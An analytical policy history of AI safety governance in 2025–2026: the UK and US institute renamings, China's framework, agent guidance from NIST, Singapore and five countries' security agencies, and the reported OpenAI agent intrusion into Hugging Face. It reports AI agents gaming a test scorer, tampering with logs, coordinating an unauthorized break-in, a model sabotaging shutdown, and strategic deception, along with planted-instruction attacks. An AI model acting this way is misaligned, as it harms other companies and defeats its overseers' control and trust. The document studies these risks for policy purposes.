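The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift in which the United States favored a hands-off approach, Europe wanted strict rules and China was expanding through state-backed companies. The middle of this debate was far from where it had been in 2023. That year Rishi Sunak quoted the statement on extinction but declined to rush into regulation, and he seemed fairly relaxed next to Kamala Harris, who wanted new laws. The same speech would have made him one of the most worried speakers in Paris. Scientists had not found AI to be safer in the meantime, and the cautious experts Yoshua Bengio described in January 2025 were, if anything, slightly more worried about loss of control than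 those in the interim report.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the original remit and lists four areas that early evaluations would probably cover. Its ministerial foreword quotes the mathematician I.J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to "take science fiction seriously". The new remit is in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and a letter that Kyle (2025) sent to a parliamentary committee ten days later.

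| Area | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, weapons, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse |
| Harm to society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, effects on democracy | No focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| Safeguards | How people break them, and how to improve them | Not listed separately |
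| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, adapting to human attempts to intervene | Risks "from the models themselves" |

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". He told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This seems inconsistent with the 2023 paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for evaluation. Kyle may have been describing what the staff had spent their time on, since the paper described the four areas only as likely subjects.

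The government did not abandon its work on bias altogether. Kyle pointed to a separate program, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and to his department's work on AI assurance. But funding solutions to bias is different from testing the most advanced models for it, and he did not say who would do the testing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the closer partnership with the military, warning that frontier models have their own security weaknesses.

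The government remained concerned about loss of control after the change. Kyle cited Bengio's report in the letter and wrote that Britain "cannot afford to ignore" risks from the models themselves. The press release mentions only risks from people who use AI to do harm, so anyone who read only that would have thought the government had lost interest in misalignment. But that July the institute launched an alignment research fund of about £15 million.

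### The American institute becomes a center

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. A year earlier, NIST had based the institute's strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

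Much of the work carried over. The center would remain part of NIST and continue to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models and help write guidelines. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The second duty is awkward for a testing body because its evaluators might find a danger that a foreign law addresses well, which would give them reason to defend that law despite their instruction to oppose burdensome rules.

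Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was pleased that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks fits MacKenzie's reading better, although the reasons Lutnick gave for them are closer to Carvao's.

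Lutnick wanted the center's evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This sets an evidence threshold like the one in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Researchers had already demonstrated deception by AI models in experiments, so it could have met that threshold. But all three of his examples are about what people might do with AI, or to it. "Such as" leaves room for other risks, but a small staff will probably start with those listed.

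### What the Action Plan asked of NIST

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In it, the White House told NIST to remove every mention of climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that AI systems had to reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’*, 2025). He was talking about the models the government buys, but the instruction to NIST served the same policy.

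According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so there were no such references to remove. The White House may have had in mind NIST's Generative AI Profile, which shares the framework's main title and covers false and misleading content. The instruction on diversity did apply to existing guidance, because NIST had recommended diverse teams for managing AI risk.

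The dispute over the framework was about social and environmental harms, and it left the framework's 2023 treatment of catastrophe unchanged. The White House did not ask NIST to delete the sentence about halting development when catastrophic risks are present, or to add an entry on misalignment.

The White House was more willing to consider future risks from frontier models than Lutnick's phrase suggested. It wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Although these risks were still a forecast, it asked CAISI to test for them with developers, partly because the dangers of American models are likely to appear in rivals' models soon afterwards.

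The plan's firmest safety measure applied to laboratories. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Tests for AI developers were voluntary. Screening by DNA suppliers can stop an attacker whichever chatbot the attacker used, but there is no similar checkpoint for a misaligned agent acting over the internet.

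The White House also acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes their behavior hard to predict. It asked the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to lead a program on interpretability (explaining why a model produced an answer), control and resistance to attack. Among safety researchers, AI control usually means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The White House instead justified the program by saying that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defense, but the research could also help with misalignment. The plan's request to prepare incident response teams for AI failures could help as well.

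The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about bias, misinformation and climate, but the working guidance under both left out many of the same risks. NIST's 2024 profile has no category for misalignment, and the institute's January 2025 guidance excludes accidental harm to public safety. Neither Lutnick's list nor the Action Plan's list of frontier risks includes a system that acts against its developer's intentions. Biden's executive order had named evading human control as a danger, and Trump removed the clearest official US reference to the problem when he rescinded the order.

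### Von der Leyen and the charge of hype

In Europe, an institution drew complaints for claiming too much for AI. At a conference on the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she added. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) quotes the remark as an acknowledgement that AI was upsetting policymakers' timetables.

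In November, however, more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. After a lengthy effort to get the information, they had learned that the Commission relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They feared that such claims were feeding a speculative bubble, as The National (2025) reported, and that relying on technology executives could weaken the Commission as a regulator.

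A Commission spokesperson replied briefly that von der Leyen's remark reflected responsible planning for rapid development and was not a firm prediction, according to the summary in *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*. But "We expect this to happen" sounds like a prediction. She would have done better to say that a budget needs to plan for several possibilities.

The scientists were right to question the sources, because three executives who profit from high expectations are a poor basis for a public forecast, even if they know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. But in the letter the scientists also fault the executives' statements for lacking "empirical evidence and formal proof", and nobody can formally prove a forecast. If applied evenly, that standard would rule out all warnings about future AI as well as all promises.

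The forecast has held up better than its sourcing. By the summer of 2026, agents were carrying out long technical operations without a human directing the individual steps. Whether that approaches human reasoning is hard to judge, because von der Leyen gave no test for it.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, put the number of signatories at more than 200 a week later. They argued that the speculation had entered policy through the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. Oddly, the forecast had little effect on safety policy. An official who believed that machines would soon reason like people would have grounds for stricter rules as well as more investment. The Commission did publish its Code of Practice that July, but in November it proposed delaying the AI Act's main duties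 for high-risk systems.

### China writes loss of control into its framework

Mark and Morison find a similar loosening in China. They argue that the United States, the EU and China have all moved towards lighter regulation since 2024, even though the United States worries about falling behind in innovation, the EU about a lack of trust and China about instability. They study how governments use algorithms to make decisions, and the documents they examine end in early 2025. China's official guidance on loss of control over AI became more detailed later that year.

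A standards committee under China's internet regulator published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. A year later, the committee and a computer emergency center under the same regulator released version 2.0, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Like NIST's framework, it is not binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the new version, including job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots and terrorists' use of AI to learn about weapons.

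Version 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that puts human control first. Under these principles, people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* adds that the new version makes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had made existential risks a policy consideration.

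Like NIST's advice to be able to shut down a misbehaving system, a one-click switch does little against an agent that has copied itself elsewhere or hides what it is doing. But by naming the risk, China's drafters told developers more than NIST did about why they might need the switch.

They also proposed grading AI systems by how intelligent each system is, what people use it for, and how widely. Grading by intelligence resembles the EU's rules for systemic risk because a very capable model could get a high grade before anyone had settled on a use for it. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the standards committee invited organizations to help write a formal standard for the grading. The committee had taken four months to draft a plan of standards from the first version, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote.

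Sheehan and Singer judge that China's government still gives development more weight than risk, "in both rhetoric and practice", and that control of political content has driven its binding AI rules. The Communist Party also has a particular reason to fear an AI system that escapes human control, since the system would escape the party's control too. Hong, quoted in China Daily, presented version 2.0 partly as a way of aligning with international norms, some of which the United States had by then stopped promoting.

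### New Delhi and the case against fear

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The titles of the meetings show the change in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and now the AI Impact Summit. India organized the preparatory work in seven groups, one of which dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, science, economic growth and access to computing power, which matter to countries with few data centers and no leading AI company.

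This time the United States signed the declaration, as did China. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI, and their commitments were voluntary. António Guterres gave his speech about "less hype, less fear" at the same summit. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy.

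This repeated Vance's argument that caution hurts people, and added poorer countries to those it hurts. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* had praised the Paris speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle. Fear can do damage. If a rule keeps a useful medical system off the market for a year, the patients who go without it are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty product.

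But whether fear is the greater danger depends on how the benefits lost to a rule compare with the harm it prevents. Suppose a rule on testing delays new models slightly and costs a country $5 billion a year in lost benefits, while the disaster it guards against would cost $5 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 1,000. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the country pays $5 billion a year for protection worth $50 million. Vance and Kratsios could be right about many rules, but to show it they would need to estimate how much harm each rule prevents, not just call the risk speculative.

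Critics also replied that safety helps people adopt AI. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, said of the British renaming that the public did not want AI adopted "without any assurance of safety or risk mitigation". In its Action Plan, the White House partly agreed, blaming the slow uptake of AI in large organizations on several things, including distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A speech dismissing worries about safety does not help a hospital that won't buy a system until somebody has shown it to be safe.

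Some people who argued against fear of AI wanted more regulation than the administration did. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, wrote in RealClearWorld that February that the choice between AI that destroys everything and AI that saves everything was a "false binary". He wanted compulsory testing of high-risk systems before the government buys them, oversight by specialist agencies and access for independent auditors. He also demanded, reasonably, that people who predict catastrophe explain how it would happen.

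Bengio and colleagues had offered part of an explanation earlier the same month, when they set out the conditions for loss of control. Buccino claimed, without giving evidence, that AI "has no agency" and "doesn't spontaneously develop goals". His position that its risks come from misuse, poor testing and bad incentives depended on that claim. If he is right, ordinary product regulation is probably enough. Five months later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it.

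## The first official guidance for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

While politicians argued about whether fear of AI was holding countries back, technical staff in several governments were working out what an organization should do before it lets an AI agent act on its behalf. NIST and Singapore both published documents on agents in January 2026, and security agencies from five countries followed in May. All of these documents were written before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

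### What agents add

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may pay an invoice before anyone notices the mistake. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy, which together determine how much it can do. The action-space is the range of actions the agent has permission to take, which depends mostly on its tools. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to act. An agent that can use a web browser has a very large action-space, but little autonomy if a person approves every click.

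Suppose an office manager goes on leave for three days and gives an agent access to her email and the company's purchasing account. She asks it to equip 20 new employees as cheaply as possible on a $40,000 budget. This is close to what agents already do. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) quotes a description of agents that work alone for hours, manage email and shop for goods.

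If the agent takes 600 actions and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of no mistakes is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because an agent plans its later steps from its earlier results, so a mistake on the first morning can spoil the next two days of work. The manager could check every action, but at a minute each that would take her ten hours.

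Four things could go wrong:

- **Stolen credential:** a thief gets the key the agent uses to sign in and orders laptops with it.
- **Planted instruction:** an attacker sends an email containing text meant for the agent, telling it to pay a different bank account.
- **Badly specified goal:** the agent tells a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that doesn't exist, because this brings the price down.
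- **Unplanned coordination:** purchasing agents at several companies notice that stock is falling and order early. Each reacts to the others, and together they cause a shortage.

The stolen credential and the planted instruction both require a criminal, but the false offer and the shortage can happen even when everyone involved is honest and every computer is secure.

### Misaligned objectives return to a NIST document

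On 8 January 2026 CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute within NIST, asked the public how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools. *Mind The Gap* points out that NIST's earlier framework, from 2023, has no separate definition of agentic AI.

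NIST asked about three kinds of risk from the models inside agents. Attackers may corrupt a model's training data or insert instructions into its input. Someone may have built a backdoor into the model. A model that nobody has tampered with may also threaten security, for example by gaming its specification or pursuing "misaligned objectives".

NIST had removed misalignment from its generative AI profile eighteen months earlier, and it did not explain why it had returned to the subject. Researchers had published much more evidence by then, and a request for information commits an agency to very little because it contains no recommendations. Treating misalignment as a security problem probably also helped, since the Commerce Secretary had told CAISI to concentrate on risks such as cybersecurity.

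However, treating an agent's behavior as a security problem limits which behavior counts. NIST asked about behavior that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional aims of computer security. Roughly, these mean that the wrong people can't read the data, nobody changes it improperly, and systems work when people need them. If the office agent searched personnel files to see who might accept a cheaper laptop, it would breach confidentiality. If it lied to a supplier about a rival offer, that might fall outside NIST's request, because the company's files would be as secure as before.

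The limit matters less for the most serious incidents, because agents that break into another company threaten its security. NIST also asked how risks differ between internal and external deployment, a useful question given the Hugging Face intrusion.

NIST did not want comments on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks, and pointed to its draft guidance on misuse. That guidance does not cover the subject NIST did want comments on. Of the two documents, only the draft guidance contains advice.

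NIST also asked which security threats arise only when several agents work together, but left that question off its list of nine priorities for respondents with little time. It was more interested in adoption, warning that security risks could "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations" and asking how much they already did. Concern for adoption gives companies a good reason to prevent failures that would put customers off, but a weaker reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

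### An account, a target or a source of harm

An organization can think of an AI agent as an account to secure, like an employee's login. It can also think of the agent as a target that attackers want to take over, or as something that might cause harm without being attacked. In its work on agents, NIST has mostly treated them as accounts and targets.

The account view is clearest in two posts on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher and Galluzzo's *Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation* (August 2026) and Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026). They belong to a series on identity (which agent is acting), authentication (how it proves this) and authorization (what it may do). If the office agent uses the manager's login, the records will show that she placed every order. If it has its own login, the company can see what the agent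 did, restrict it, and cancel its access without locking out the manager.

Giving each agent an identity does little to prevent the false offer to the supplier, because the agent was allowed to send email. The records would show which agent sent the offer, which would help the company investigate.

The target view is clearest in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft from 9 November 2026, in which Hamin and colleagues (2026) classify attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. (They write "SI systems" because the US government has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September.) A shared vocabulary for attacks would help someone trying to protect the office agent from planted instructions. But a classification built around attackers has no obvious place for harmful acts that involve no attacker.

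NIST's broader program has a similar emphasis. CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the aims include wide adoption "with confidence" and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

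NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* aims for each agent to work "securely on behalf of its users". Alignment could fit under that aim, because an agent that pursued the wrong goal would not meet it. But the research the announcement names is on security and identity. Better protocols could even make unplanned coordination more common, because agents that can easily work together can also easily affect one another. That is a reason to test agents in groups while the protocols are still new.

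Two other projects are useful however an organization thinks of its agents. NIST is adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI, with planned versions for single agents and for groups of them. Controls that restrict what an agent can reach limit the damage whether the cause is a thief, an attacker or a bad goal. Monitoring can reveal all three, and is the subject of the March 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues. That report covers deployed systems, so it is less useful to a laboratory that is still testing a model.

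NIST had good reasons to begin with identity and attacks. It has worked on both for decades, companies know how to apply the results, and criminals were certain to target agents with access to money. Misalignment in agents was less well documented until the summer, and US guidance on agent incidents followed in October.

### What commenters asked NIST to add

In May, NIST published its summary of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about these threats hold back adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, standards, and help with sharing information. The summary's abstract does not mention misaligned objectives.

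In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) described an agent that uses its legitimate access to pursue the wrong objectives, and compared it to a disloyal employee. Ordinary security tools mostly look for unauthorized users. They may miss this kind of agent because it is authorized, and each of its actions may be permitted even when the whole sequence is harmful.

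Mallah also asked NIST to consider groups of agents as a whole, since their interactions can produce harmful behavior even if each agent passes its own tests. The safeguards in the response include permissions that expire, human approval for anything irreversible, a limit on how many agents an agent can create, and assessment by people with no commercial interest in the product. Mallah wanted the main controls to be simple rules enforced outside the model, with AI supervisors only as a supplement, because a supervisor may share the weaknesses of the system it supervises.

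In support, Mallah cited tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and argued that NIST should treat such results as a baseline and not as a remote possibility. The tests are strong evidence that the behavior can occur, but an office manager can't use them to estimate how often it will occur when an agent buys laptops, because researchers design these tests to find out whether a model will do such a thing at all. Mallah also inferred that future systems would show the behavior more reliably. They might, but developers are trying to train it out, and the tests alone can't show whether that training will work.

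For higher-risk deployments, Mallah wanted monitoring systems to be able to shut an agent down without waiting for a person, but this could also stop many harmless agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is doing something dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of dangerous agents but also stops 1% of harmless ones. It will stop about 100 harmless agents for each dangerous one. That is well worth accepting if the agents control a bank's payments, but a nuisance if they book meeting rooms. Mallah's proposal to vary oversight with an agent's autonomy, authority, possible impact and setting is a sensible way to handle this.

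### Singapore's "balanced approach"

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, called it part of a "practical and balanced approach" that sets guardrails while leaving space for innovation. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents.

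IMDA described the risks of agents as "familiar", because agents are software built on language models and inherit the faults of both. That description fits a stolen credential better than it fits a market in which agents react to one another. IMDA itself warned that agents working together may compete or coordinate in ways nobody intended. A later version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* 1.5, has a separate section on systemic and multi-agent risks.

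IMDA listed five kinds of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorized actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The list is easy to use because it names outcomes rather than causes. A company can plan for a wrong payment without settling whether a hacker or a model error will cause it. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the office agent lies to a supplier, somebody will have to change its instructions or training, and a company that records only an "erroneous action" may not realize this.

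A company following the framework would first rate the office agent's risk, and the rating would be worrying. Payments leave little room for error, and sent emails can't be taken back. The agent also deals with outside systems, can change data as well as read it, and chooses its own steps, which makes it less predictable. IMDA would have the company give the agent only the tools it needs, perhaps make it follow a set procedure, and give it its own identity tied to a responsible person or department. The manager should not be able to give the agent powers she doesn't have.

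IMDA then suggests requiring a person's approval at important points, and its examples of irreversible actions include payments and sending messages. Suppose the agent makes 40 purchases and sends 300 emails. At two minutes each, approving the purchases takes 80 minutes and approving the emails takes ten hours. The company will be tempted to require approval only for purchases, and then nobody will read the false offer before it goes out. Even someone who read it might not know it was false.

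IMDA recognized this problem. It wrote that "a balance needs to be struck" because people can't continuously supervise every agent, and noted that people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. It recommended short, clear approval requests, regular checks on whether approvals still catch mistakes, and automated monitoring. Balance here means deciding how much human attention to give each action, which is more useful than asking whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about AI. But as under NIST's framework, each organization decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

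### Six security agencies advise caution

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more direct about misalignment than NIST's request. The agencies warn that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve a goal but defeat its purpose. In their example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts.

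They also write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", including misrepresenting their actions to avoid a shutdown. Two American security agencies thus signed a warning about deceptive AI while the administration was campaigning against speculative fears. The agencies were describing behavior that researchers had already observed, so the warning did not really contradict that campaign. But they could have left it out, as NIST did in 2024.

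One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the office agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, checking permissions each time an agent uses them, and having people decide in advance which actions need approval.

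Their overall advice is stricter than Singapore's. Organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and should consider eliminating a tedious process instead of automating it. On this advice, the manager shouldn't give an agent both her email and the company's money. Many organizations won't be so careful. The agencies themselves say that agents increasingly support critical work in infrastructure and defense, which is not low-risk.

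Their advice on goals is less complete. They suggest comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved version to detect drift. The office agent would pass this check because it is still pursuing the goal its manager approved, "the lowest possible price". They also suggest explicit rules about what an agent must not do, which would work better here if someone anticipated the problem and included a rule against lying to suppliers.

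### Berkeley extends NIST's framework from outside

In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, urged NIST to cover misalignment, and they later wrote their own additions to NIST's framework. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to track badly specified objectives even before anyone can measure the risk. It also lists losing control of a system among the factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. It advises developers to set limits on unacceptable risk, and uses NIST's sentence about stopping development as an example. It leaves agents for a future version.

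A separate profile for agents, by Nada Madkour and five co-authors, came out in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports their view that methods designed for individual models are inadequate for agents that make independent decisions and set their own sub-goals. According to Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, the profile's loss-of-control risks include misalignment, reward hacking and collusion between agents.

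The office manager would benefit most from having misalignment on the list before the agent starts work. Someone at the company would ask what an instruction to find the lowest price might encourage the agent to do, and could then require honest dealing and a proper warranty.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the Berkeley profile identifies real risks, including agents that undermine oversight, but objects that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". A safeguard that depends on an agent's cooperation offers little protection against an agent that resists oversight. The same objection applies to parts of the other guidance. It is most serious for a developer testing its most capable model, and less so for a company using an agent to buy office equipment, where most failures will be mundane and ordinary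 controls can stop them.

The Berkeley profiles add misalignment to NIST's framework without changing its structure, which shows that the framework always had room for the subject. But both the profiles and the framework are voluntary, and a company can follow NIST's guidance faithfully without reading the profiles.

### Who covers which failure

| Failure | NIST's agent work | Singapore | Berkeley's agent profile | Joint security guidance |
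|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Yes, through the work on identity | Yes, through agent identities and limited permissions | Through the general security advice in NIST's framework | Yes |
| Planted instruction | Yes, in the request and the draft on attacks | Yes | Through the general security advice in NIST's framework | Yes |
| Badly specified goal | Raised in the request, if it threatens security | No category of its own | Yes | Yes, mainly as a security risk |
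| Unplanned coordination | Raised as a question | Yes, with more in version 1.5 | Yes, including collusion | Yes, as instability among interacting agents |

Official guidance is most consistent about failures that involve a criminal. The joint guidance goes further than NIST's request or Singapore's framework on badly specified goals, and the Berkeley profile treats them as a loss-of-control problem as well as a security problem.

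The guidance covers coordination less well than the entries suggest. Singapore's examples concern agents inside one organization, which can monitor them all. In the shortage, the agents belong to different companies, and each company sees only its own reasonable order. NIST came closer when it asked how people manage an agent's interactions with other agent systems, but a company can't monitor its competitors' purchasing. Someone who can see the whole market, such as a regulator or the operator of a trading platform, would have to do that.

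*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls for a risk framework specifically for agents. It recommends assessing the whole sequence of an agent's plans, tool choices and actions, because a harmless-looking result can come from a bad process. An assessor who saw only the office agent's final report would find 20 laptops bought under budget and miss the false offer in the emails.

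Until somebody writes such a framework, the most dependable safeguards for the office agent are those that work regardless of why it fails. If the purchasing system refuses any payment that would take the total above $40,000, the company can lose no more than that through the account, whether the cause is a thief, a planted instruction or a bad plan. A spending limit doesn't protect the supplier who receives the false offer, though, because the agent can email the offer without spending anything.

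## Agent incidents bring loss of control into US guidance, July to December 2026

In the week of 7 to 13 July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Before then, US officials who left loss of control out of their guidance could say that they had no serious real-world case to learn from. After the break-in, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents had behaved and why. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

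About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. At least one agent described another's activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the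 test's solutions. But METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the scoring program worked.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score, not to harm Hugging Face. The boat-racing problem of 2016 had recurred in systems that could reach other companies' computers. Which account is right still matters for prevention. A developer can keep agents from stealing answers by not storing them anywhere an agent might look, but agents trying to understand the scorer may go wherever they might learn about it.

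METR's evidence has limits. The noze article reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so reading the records of a test, as NIST advises evaluators to do, may not reveal what happened. OpenAI also set the terms of access. The investigators wrote that it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* found the terms far too restrictive. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should compel it after serious incidents if companies would not agree.

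METR had asked companies to log such incidents and open the worst to outside researchers, and had documented dozens of others across the industry. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials could no longer treat the problem as confined to one company.

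### What counts as a control incident

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do not act as their operators intend. The document refers to AI as "SI", following an executive order signed in September. NIST's authors came from its center for advanced AI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

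The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

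An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. An office agent that pays the wrong account because of a planted instruction is still following an instruction, so the agencies would not treat the payment as the primary cause of a control incident. They exclude the actions of a deliberately backdoored model for the same reason.

The exclusion separates two problems that need different fixes. A company can respond to an attacker by blocking their access, but that won't remove the cause when nobody instructed the agent to act as it did. In that case, the cause lies in the agent, the task or the training.

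A footnote also distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but a control incident can also involve machinery, money or unauthorized contact with other people. This definition is broader than the scope of NIST's January request for information, which was limited to security. The office agent's false offer to a supplier could now count as a control incident if it broke an implicit policy against lying.

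The definition will be hard to apply. When an incident begins, nobody may know whether an attacker is involved. It is also unclear how to classify an agent that acts on a message from another agent. If fellow agents count as "adversarial" sources, most of the 700 that attacked Hugging Face may have been following instructions. The words "one or more SI agents" support a more sensible reading, in which investigators look at the group as a whole and ask whether any person directed it. The agencies also left severity scores for future work, so each company will have to decide which actions are "significant".

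The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An example would be an engineer stopping a run after the agent starts looking for a way around its restrictions.

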